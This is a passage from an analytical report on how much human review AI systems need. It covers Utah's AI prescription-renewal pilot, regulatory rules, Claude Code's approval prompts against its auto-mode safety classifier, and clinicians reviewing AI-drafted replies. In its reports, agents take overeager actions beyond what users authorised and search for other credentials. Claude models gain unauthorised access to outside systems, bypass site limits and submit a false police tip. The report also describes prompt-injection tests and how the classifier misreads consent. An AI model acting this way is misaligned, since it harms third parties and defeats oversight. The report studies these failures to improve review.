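
| Errors found | Upper bound after 250 cases | Upper bound after 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
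| 1 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 4.2% | 1.0% |

If 250 patients each made one request and the AI recommended renewal for 72%, physicians would review 180 recommendations. Suppose two physicians both declined to approve the same five, a share close to the 3% in the first five months. The upper bound on the share that both would decline to approve would then be nearly 6%.

A second Utah pilot, in which Legion's AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, does have pass marks. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians' agreement with the AI must exceed 98% on the first 250 requests and 99% on the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Doctronic's agreement rates of 91% and 97% would both miss the first mark, although its drugs cover a much wider range of illnesses.

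Even with pass marks, an AI can pass or fail by chance. If physicians would disagree with an AI 3% of the time in the long run, it has about a 13% chance of passing a test that allows four disagreements in 250. If they would disagree 1% of the time, well within the limit, it has about an 11% chance of failing. A longer first stage would reduce both risks, but physicians would have to review more renewals in advance.

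These calculations also assume that physicians notice every error. If they catch only a third, as in the experiment with patient messages, finding no errors in 250 patients is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3.6%. The state could estimate the share of errors physicians catch by planting a few known errors among the renewals, provided someone removed them before they reached a pharmacy.

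Another assumption is that later patients resemble the earlier ones. If ten of the 250 take a blood thinner and all ten renewals are right, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26%. A separate count for each drug class, as the press described, would give much better evidence about the dangerous classes. Results from ordinary patients also provide little evidence of how the software responds to people who try to trick it. According to the state's status page, an outside test found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse, and hard stops prevent the software from dispensing controlled drugs.

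The software may also change. If Doctronic adjusted it to approve all 87 requests that physicians thought it had escalated needlessly, it would approve about 12% more renewals. But the software can't yet distinguish those requests from the 193 it was right to escalate, so a looser setting would probably approve some of both. The earlier reviews would then describe a more cautious system than the one in use. The agreement counts patients from the start of the pilot, but a safer rule would restart at least part of the count after a significant update.

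### What sampling can catch

In phase two, physicians review every renewal, but only after it has gone out. For lisinopril, this may be nearly as good as prior review. A physician who finds a problem the next day can phone the patient, who has probably taken only one more tablet. A patient on a blood thinner could start bleeding before the physician calls.

In phase three, physicians never see most of the software's errors. Suppose the software approves 2,000 renewals a month and 1% are wrong. Physicians reviewing a 5% sample would see 100 renewals and, on average, one of the 20 errors. The other 19 patients would get no benefit from the review unless it led the company to fix a shared cause. If physicians catch only a third of the errors they see, they would notice about one every three months.

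Sampling is more useful for measuring the error rate, where the number of renewals sampled matters far more than the percentage. If a month's sample of 100 contains no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3%. If the service had only 200 renewals a month, a 5% sample would contain ten, and the upper bound with no errors would be 26%. At 20,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample would mean 1,000 reviews, probably more than the state needs for a single overall figure. A rule requiring 300 reviews a month, or all renewals if there are fewer, would keep the upper bound at about 1% when the sample has no errors, for any service with at least 300 renewals a month.

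The share of renewals that physicians review can also vary by drug. They could read every renewal of a blood thinner and one in fifty for allergy tablets. To estimate the overall error rate, the company would then have to weight each group's error rate by its share of all renewals.

### Why agreement is not a patient outcome

Doctronic's reviewers used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether renewal was appropriate, so they could make the same mistakes. If the AI fails to find out that a patient taking lisinopril is pregnant, the physician may also approve the renewal, and the mistake would go undetected even with an agreement rate of 100%.

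Outcomes are also harder to observe. Doctronic must report harm from a renewal when it becomes aware of it, but a patient who collapses from high potassium may go to a hospital where no one knows about Doctronic. The lack of serious incident reports after three months is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially with so few patients. If one renewal in 2,000 led to serious harm, there would be less than a 50% chance of even one case among all 1,250 patients in the first two phases.

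Agreement can also understate the service's benefit. The state's memorandum cites estimates that link about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed, and about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. An AI that makes somewhat more mistakes than a careful physician could still leave patients better off if they would otherwise go without their medicines, but it could do net harm to patients who would have seen that physician anyway.

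To find out which of these is more common, the state would need to compare blood pressure, hospital visits and whether patients kept taking their drugs among similar patients with and without the service. According to the memorandum, people who choose Doctronic may differ from other patients in unmeasured ways. Random assignment would solve this. For example, the state could randomly give some applicants access immediately and others after six months. The state had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases, according to the status page. Some of the later results may therefore come from patients whose cases physicians no longer review beforehand, although that is the arrangement the state needs to evaluate.

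One reason to insist on this comparison is that experts rated care at Penda Health more highly, but patients were not shown to benefit.

### Matching review to the drug

A count of patients is useful while the main uncertainty is how often the software is wrong. But it doesn't reflect the possible loss from each error, which is far greater for a wrongly renewed blood thinner than for a wrongly renewed allergy tablet. By the break-even formula, physicians might reasonably stop reviewing allergy tablet renewals after a few hundred cases but keep reviewing blood thinner renewals indefinitely.

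In its May memorandum, the state moved in this direction. It proposed to:

- remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, from the list
- have the software ask about bleeding, injuries to the brain, new drugs and planned operations before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which prevent clots, and escalate after any worrying answer
- require recent laboratory results for those three drugs, a physician visit at about 90 days and a physician's review twice a year after that
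- require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug that can disturb the body's salts
- ban automatic renewal of short courses of steroids, and require regular physician visits for long-term prednisone

The state's slides report that it has removed one drug and clarified the process for others.

These changes fit expected loss better, but they weaken another argument in the same memorandum. It recommends encouraging patients to share their medical records with Doctronic without requiring them to, arguing that the list already excludes the drugs for which a full record matters most. But the proposed rules for blood thinners and chlorthalidone depend on laboratory results, and so does renewing lisinopril safely. Surescripts' dispensing records don't reliably include those results, so if a patient declines to share a record, the software has to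 rely on what the patient remembers.

Liability also affects how carefully the company checks. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A company that expects to pay no more than $200 for a wrong renewal has little financial reason to spend $5 checking each renewal. The memorandum proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. Mello had already warned, in comments reported by TechTarget, that the contract left Doctronic's accountability unclear. She also warned that companies may make significant changes to a tool after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

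### Three other ways to draw the line

Other rules decide how much human involvement a system needs without counting cases.

| Rule | What the amount of review depends on | How well it tracks expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's agreement | Patients treated so far, the drug and the case | Partly, and better with the proposed rules for particular drugs |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Whether a clinician can check the reasons for the advice | Reflects the chance of catching an error more than its cost |
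| California's SB 1120 | Whether the insurer refuses or changes care | Reflects who bears the loss, but not how large it is |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | The field in which people use the system | Roughly, by category |

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains which software a 2016 law exempts from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must advise health professionals, must not analyse medical images or similar signals, and must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. A program that recommends a lower dose and shows the kidney test and guideline behind it could qualify, but one that gives only a risk score from an undisclosed formula probably would not. The FDA also considers whether the clinician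 has time to check, so software that gives some kinds of emergency advice does not qualify.

In the break-even formula, this test concerns the catch rate. It has little to do with the size of the loss, since advice about chemotherapy and advice about a skin cream can both be exempt, although the FDA can regulate exempt software again if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely. People who are able to check advice may still not check it. The physicians who missed errors in AI-drafted messages could have read the patients' messages themselves.

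The revised guidance is less strict about software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The 2022 version favoured lists of options, on the theory that clinicians who have to choose will think harder. In the experiment where radiologists saw GPT-4's ranked lists, the lists seemed to make them more likely to repeat the model's errors, which gives some reason to doubt that theory.

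Doctronic's software talks directly to patients, so the exemption for software that advises professionals doesn't cover it. Utah's waiver cannot settle how federal law applies, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). An FDA spokesperson told the AP that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots.

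California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must make those decisions after considering the patient's history and the treating clinician's recommendation. The law does not similarly bar software from approving requests. Texas and Arizona have also passed laws that restrict automated denials.

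This asymmetry can make economic sense. In an invented example, 2% of an insurer's automatic decisions are wrong, a wrong denial costs the patient $10,000 in worse health, and a wrong approval costs the insurer $1,000 for needless treatment. A reviewer who costs $15 per case and catches half of the errors prevents, on average, $100 of loss per denial but only $10 per approval, so only the denials are worth reviewing. The insurer also has a reason of its own to look for wrong approvals because it pays for them, while wrong denials save it money.

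But the law requires a professional's decision for every denial, whether of cancer surgery or of a slightly more expensive cream. A wrong approval can also injure the patient, for example by paying for an unnecessary operation, although the treating doctor has at least recommended it. Requiring human review only for denials would be harder to defend for prescription renewals. Doctronic's software sends doubtful requests to a physician and, from phase two, approves the rest by itself. The pharmacist may then be the only person who can stop a wrong approval from reaching the patient.

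Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop the system. The Act classes systems as high-risk mainly by their use, such as hiring, credit scoring, marking exams or serving as a safety component of a regulated product. It exempts some systems in these fields that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people.

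These requirements were due to apply from August 2026 in fields such as hiring and credit. Amendments agreed in 2026, known as the digital omnibus, moved that date to December 2, 2027. They also set a date of August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Sorting systems by field matches expected loss only roughly, because the stakes vary widely within each field. An AI that rejects applicants for a two-week summer job is in the same category as one that does so for a permanent post. Article 14 partly corrects for this by requiring oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it leaves the developer and the user to work out what that means. It doesn't require prior review of every decision or set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a company could give a reviewer a stop button but assign them far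 too many cases to read.

It sets a fixed amount of review only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although lawmakers can waive this requirement in policing, migration and border control if they consider it disproportionate. If each person catches half of the false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch three-quarters. They will probably catch fewer, because both compare the same two faces, and a stranger who closely resembles the suspect is likely to mislead them both.

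## Approval prompts for software agents

Physicians in Utah's pilot have to approve renewals for 250 patients before the software acts alone. A programmer can face that many approval requests within days from a coding agent, an AI model that reads and edits a program's files and runs commands on the user's computer. Some of the most detailed data on how people handle these requests come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. During 2026, Anthropic replaced most of the requests with an automatic check.

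### From asking to checking automatically

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug in the software that pays a company's invoices. The agent searches the project's files, edits one of them, runs a test and uploads the corrected version to a server that colleagues share. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a Manual mode in which the agent may read the project's files freely but has to stop before most actions that change a file, run a command or use the network. The screen shows the proposed action, and the agent waits until the programmer approves or refuses it.

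Many programmers avoid these prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users who ran Claude Code from a command line had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Without an automatic check, these users would often run commands with no check at all.

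Auto mode, Anthropic's substitute for approval prompts, sorts actions into three autonomy tiers, as the company described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026).

| Action | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or searching the project's files | Runs | Runs |
| Editing a file inside the project | Asks the user | Runs |
| Most other actions, such as running commands, using the web or changing files elsewhere | Asks the user | Goes to a classifier |

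Edits inside the project pass without a check because programmers normally keep their files under version control, software that stores earlier versions. They can reverse a bad edit later, so reviewing edits afterward is enough. This works only for saved versions. Anthropic later gave the classifier information about unsaved work to consider when it checks a command that might discard that work.

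The classifier is a second AI model that blocks or allows each remaining action before it takes effect. Its rules cover actions that destroy data, send private material outside, weaken security or interfere with other people's work. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user told the agent to cancel "my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have been a colleague's. The classifier is meant to block actions based on such guesses unless the user has clearly authorized them.

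The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve something dangerous. A human reviewer usually sees the explanations too, and could be persuaded in the same way.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user, or ends the session if no user is present. Random false alarms would seldom trigger this rule. At the false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured in March, 20 wrongful blocks would take about 5,000 ordinary actions on average. But because only blocks lead to escalation, the rule does not protect against a dangerous action that the classifier allows.

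### Misses and false alarms

The classifier runs a quick filter on every action it receives, then re-examines only the flagged actions with a slower check that uses written reasoning. Anthropic tested both stages on ordinary actions by its own employees, on real "overeager" actions, in which the agent exceeded what the user had authorized, and on artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
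|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes most false alarms but also allows some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. Suppose one action in 5,000 is dangerous. For every 10,000 actions, the slower check then prevents about 810 wrongful blocks and lets through about 0.2 more dangerous actions. This reduces total damage unless a missed action does nearly 4,000 times as much damage as a wrongful block. A wrongful block usually makes the agent try once more, so deleting a customer database could easily be that much worse.

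Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but the test included only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The actions came from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged one afterwards. The test therefore omits overeager actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on those.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but mistook something in the conversation for the user's consent. The user has an advantage here because they know whether they meant to allow a deletion, even though they may not understand a long command.

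If one action in 5,000 is dangerous, the classifier, with its false-alarm rate of 0.4%, would block about 40 harmless actions per 10,000 and fewer than two dangerous ones. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on Anthropic's site, reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as a sign that the classifier is useful. But false alarms alone would produce a block in 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 actions. Gusto would have to examine a sample of the blocked actions to estimate how many were dangerous.

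The share of dangerous actions that auto mode misses also depends heavily on the test. Apollo Research, an outside testing firm, built attacks to expose auto mode's weaknesses. Anthropic then strengthened auto mode, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a miss rate of 81%. They attribute the higher rate to the different kind of work.

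### A dangerous command among routine ones

Whether those misses are acceptable depends on how many a person would catch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

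The testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures are detailed enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of six. Adding their review to auto mode would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Someone who clicks through prompts after auto mode has screened the commands would therefore add very little.

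The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change. The decline resembles alert fatigue in medicine, although people who reach 50 prompts may also be the ones who click fastest. Even the early rate is about half the catch rate of the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted patient messages.

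These rates make routine prompts hard to justify. Suppose each prompt takes five seconds of a programmer's time, worth 10 cents, and one command in 5,000 is dangerous. If the programmer catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, the prompts are worth their cost only if the average dangerous command would do more than about $3,700 of damage. If the programmer catches only 5%, the threshold is $10,000. The true cost is probably higher, because the agent stops working until the programmer returns.

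One reason for caution about the experiment is that Anthropic sells Claude Code, which is more attractive if it can run longer without interruption. The testers also did not own the code, so their mistakes had no real consequences, as in the medical simulations, and they may have been less careful than programmers at work. But dangerous commands are probably rarer at work, which makes them easier to miss.

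The experiment also used clearly dangerous commands, whereas many overeager actions look reasonable to anyone who does not know exactly what the user meant. Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so the comparison leaves out false corrections. Still, real programmers would have to catch six and a half times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match auto mode's result.

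Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the equipment and software that customers depend on. But in Manual mode the person replaces the classifier, so someone who switches to it and then responds to prompts as the testers did would be worse protected than before. The advice makes sense only for a reviewer who will be far more careful than the testers were. In March, Anthropic accepted that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully.

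Some users work this way. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when working on production systems and verifies each action by hand. He weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, checks comments on colleagues' code before they go out, and a manager at the health company Garner Health does not let auto mode approve messages to other people, which can't be taken back once they have been read.

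### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review from May to June 2026, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had requested it. A score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm scored 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested.

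An advantage of the comparison is that users were working on their own projects. But flagged sessions are not a random sample, and how they were selected could create the gap. Suppose Anthropic followed 10,000 sessions in each mode and serious harm occurred in 24 of each. If the safety systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic would need to report harm as a share of all sessions to rule this out.

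Users also chose their mode. Kunsman, for example, uses manual approval where the possible damage is greatest, and the documentation recommends it for sensitive work. Such choices would give the manual group more opportunities for serious harm. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity, so production work is less likely to explain all of the difference, but riskier users or tasks could still produce harm at every level. Randomly assigning users to the two modes would show whether the mode itself causes the difference.

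### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts, listing, for example, the files it will change to fix the invoice bug and how it will test the result. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. Anthropic interprets this difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

That is plausible because the agent presents a plan once, while the programmer is still thinking about the task. The plan is written in ordinary language and takes little effort to correct because the agent has not done the work yet. Commands come up for approval in the middle of the work, when refusing one may delay something the programmer wants.

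A programmer may reject a plan because it contains an error, but they may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another software library or want a smaller change. The agent often can't predict these preferences. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, when Claude Code stopped by itself, it most often did so to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of such stops). Many of these choices probably had more than one acceptable answer.

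So neither the 39% nor the 3% is a catch rate. If one command in 5,000 is dangerous, 10,000 prompts would include about two dangerous commands, so at most two of the 300 refusals can concern dangerous commands, and the rest have other causes. Anthropic reported in March that users approved 93% of single actions, and in August that they approved 97%. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have improved, or Anthropic may have counted differently. Researchers could plant the same mistake in a plan and in a command and compare how many people notice it in each.

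Even after a person carefully reviews and approves an agent's plan, the agent's later actions still need to be checked, because overeager actions often begin with an unexpected obstacle. In one case in Anthropic's records, an agent met a login error partway through a task and started looking for other credentials. No sensible plan would have mentioned this search, since the error had not happened yet.

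### From approving to interrupting

People change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. In the February study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all of its own actions in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the moment the agent stops.)

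Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The figures fit that account, but they don't show whether the interruptions came in time. A user who doesn't approve each step beforehand has more mistakes left to interrupt. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

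People can interrupt an agent only while they are watching it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns exceeded 45 minutes. At Nuro, an agent ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three proposed changes for the morning. An engineer who sleeps through such a run can review the changes before colleagues adopt them, but can't interrupt the agent overnight.

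Agents can also stop to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments. But users can't answer a clarifying question by clicking "yes" without reading it, as they can with an approval prompt.

The same study covers agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. About 73% of their actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Involvement was lower on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%). Claude classified the actions from limited context, and "involved" doesn't mean that the person checked the action. If people caught dangerous commands only as often as the testers did, an agent would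 still carry out most of them even with a person approving every step.

### Evidence from another developer

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, compared the two products on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of the agent. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using attacks that could lead to stolen data or fraud.

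| Product and model | Attacks that succeeded with automatic review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, recent Claude models | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

Auto-review prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Codex. Auto mode had almost nothing to prevent, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. The result is therefore better evidence about the models than about auto mode. Repeating a scenario ten times also adds less information than testing ten different ones. With the 72 scenarios as the sample, finding no successful attacks is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

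OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the comparison may already have been out of date. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who had predicted a disaster involving coding agents, wrote that he would be glad to be wrong but would like to see more independent confirmation. Neither product's figures in this test show how often a person reviewing the same actions would have stopped the attacks.

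### What late detection costs

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. The actions included submitting a sensitive form and working around restrictions on data. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

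Much can depend on luck, as when a false murder tip from an AI model went to a Philadelphia police spam folder. The model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted the tip on July 18 through a police website for unsolved murders, according to Wilson (2026), in *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*. It wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and described seeing someone who matched the description, as IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports. It left the name and contact fields empty.

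Anthropic told the police about the false tip on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after its model submitted the tip. If a detective had followed the tip in July, a warning in October would have come too late to prevent wasted work or an interview with an innocent person. A warning the next day might have prevented both. The tip went to a spam folder, which limited the harm, but a company can't count on the recipient's filter. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police were also angry that they had not heard for months.

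Late detection also makes the search harder. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier and more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests that a configuration mistake had connected to the internet. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search left out some relevant records. It did not find the fourth, which dated from January, until August.

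It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million would have taken a person about 77 years of full-time work. Retrospective review on this scale has to be mostly automatic, so it depends on another system that can miss incidents.

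A company that discovers a problem late may also have to restrict far more than the actions that caused it. After the October findings, Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. That protects outside websites, but it also stops harmless tests that need the web. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures if the test instructions had clearly stated the targets, permitted actions and limits on network use. Anthropic also notes that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so better instructions in its own tests would not remove the problem elsewhere.

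## Placing review in an agent that drafts and acts

An agent that handles a clinic's inbox raises the same problem as one that works in a programmer's terminal. It can write the reply to a patient's message, and it can also book the visit and renew the drug that the reply mentions. How much of this a person should check depends partly on how much work checking takes, which hospitals have measured for the written replies.

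### What it costs to review a draft

In the summer of 2023, UC San Diego Health began giving physicians AI-written drafts of replies to patients. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 52 volunteers to get the drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 colleagues who got none. Across 10,679 replies, physicians with drafts spent 21.8% longer reading before they began to reply, and their replies were 17.9% longer. Their writing time fell by 5.9%, which could be due to chance.

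Stanford Health Care ran a five-week pilot that same summer. When a draft was available, the average clinician started from it only 20% of the time, and time per message did not change significantly. Yet among the 73 clinicians who answered surveys before and after, a mental workload score fell from 61 to 47 out of 100. The pilot had no comparison group, so enthusiasm for a new tool may explain some of that fall.

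A Dutch hospital's figures show where the time goes. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, timed 919 replies.

| How the physician replied | Reading (median) | Writing (median) | Total (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
| From a draft, keeping a fair part of it | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |
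| From a draft, discarding nearly all of it | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |

A usable draft saved about 4 seconds, and a useless one added about 14. At these medians, drafts save time only if physicians can use more than about three-quarters of those they open, and here they could use 43%. The physicians chose when to open a draft, so the three groups of messages may have differed in difficulty. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports much the same pattern in live use. Few clinicians used the drafts, nearly all edited them, and time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

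Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a later, much larger analysis by researchers there, covering 146,000 conversations. It suggests that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than they would need to write the reply themselves. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, but the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

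But nobody timed physicians in that work. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) trained models on 144,000 of the conversations, then estimated how much text a clinician would have to add to or delete from a draft to match a reply that a clinician had actually written. Based on 100 partly synthetic messages, they estimated that the best models would cut that editing by 25% to 26%. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that a draft helps substantially only if the physician edits less than 30% of it, and that editing 75% may take longer than writing a reply from scratch, so by his standard the best drafts were close to useless.

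The estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it counts every departure from one particular clinician's reply as an edit. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it cut editing by only 24%, so the AI did about as well as a colleague would have. A busy physician may well send an adequate draft instead of rewriting it to taste. The drafts' omissions are more worrying. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while small models without extra training did so in 2% of theirs.

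If checking a draft takes about as long as writing a reply, an agent can save physicians much time only on the messages they don't check, which creates pressure to check less.

### When the drafts multiply

Software companies are already under that pressure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Output meant the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reads before they take effect. By April 2026, the monthly number per active developer had risen from 21 to 44, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half.

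| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes as before, but mostly approved the extra ones without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month. For every 100 changes the company used to make, it now makes 310, and the number with no human review has risen ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

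The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The AI reviewers may have caught as much as the missing people would have. Or the human reviews may never have caught many errors of the kind that lead to a reversal, so dropping some of them did little harm. He and colleagues claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality. Many defects never lead to a reversal, and code that is getting harder to maintain would not raise the share of reversals for a long time. A reversal also requires someone to notice the problem, which is less likely when fewer people have read the code.

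The decline in review is smaller elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects, where people reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no signs of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

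### One message, five steps

Suppose the patient who takes lisinopril writes to the clinic to say that a week's tablets remain and home blood-pressure readings have crept up. An agent sorts the message as urgent or routine, sends a reply, books a visit, renews the drug at its present dose, and then raises the dose. All the values below are invented. At an assumed $3 a minute for a physician's time, a half-minute check costs $1.50. Physicians in Tai-Seale's study took roughly that long to read a message. The cost of a check includes an allowance for false corrections.

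| Step | Error rate | Loss per uncaught error | Share repairable afterwards | Cost of a check | Cost of waiting for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the message | 0.5% | $2,000 | 70% | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Send the reply | 4% | $200 | 50% | $1.50 | $0.30 |
| Book the visit | 3% | $20 | 90% | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| Renew at the same dose | 1% | $400 | 90% | $1.00 | $0.30 |
| Change the dose | 2% | $5,000 | 50% | $6.00 | $2.00 |

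The formulas for prior and retrospective review then give the best arrangement for each step. The calculation uses three catch rates: 15%, close to that of the testers who saw a dangerous command among routine prompts; one-third, as in the experiment with patient messages; and 60%, near the top of the range in the medical experiments. The first figure in brackets is the net gain per action from checking every action before it takes effect, and the second is the net gain from checking every action afterwards.

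| Step | Catch rate 15% | Catch rate one-third | Catch rate 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the message | Sample (−$1.50, −$0.45) | After ($0.33, $0.83) | Before ($3.00, $2.70) |
| Send the reply | Sample (−$0.60, −$0.90) | Before ($0.87, −$0.17) | Before ($3.00, $0.90) |
| Book the visit | Sample (−$0.66, −$0.42) | Sample (−$0.55, −$0.32) | Sample (−$0.39, −$0.18) |
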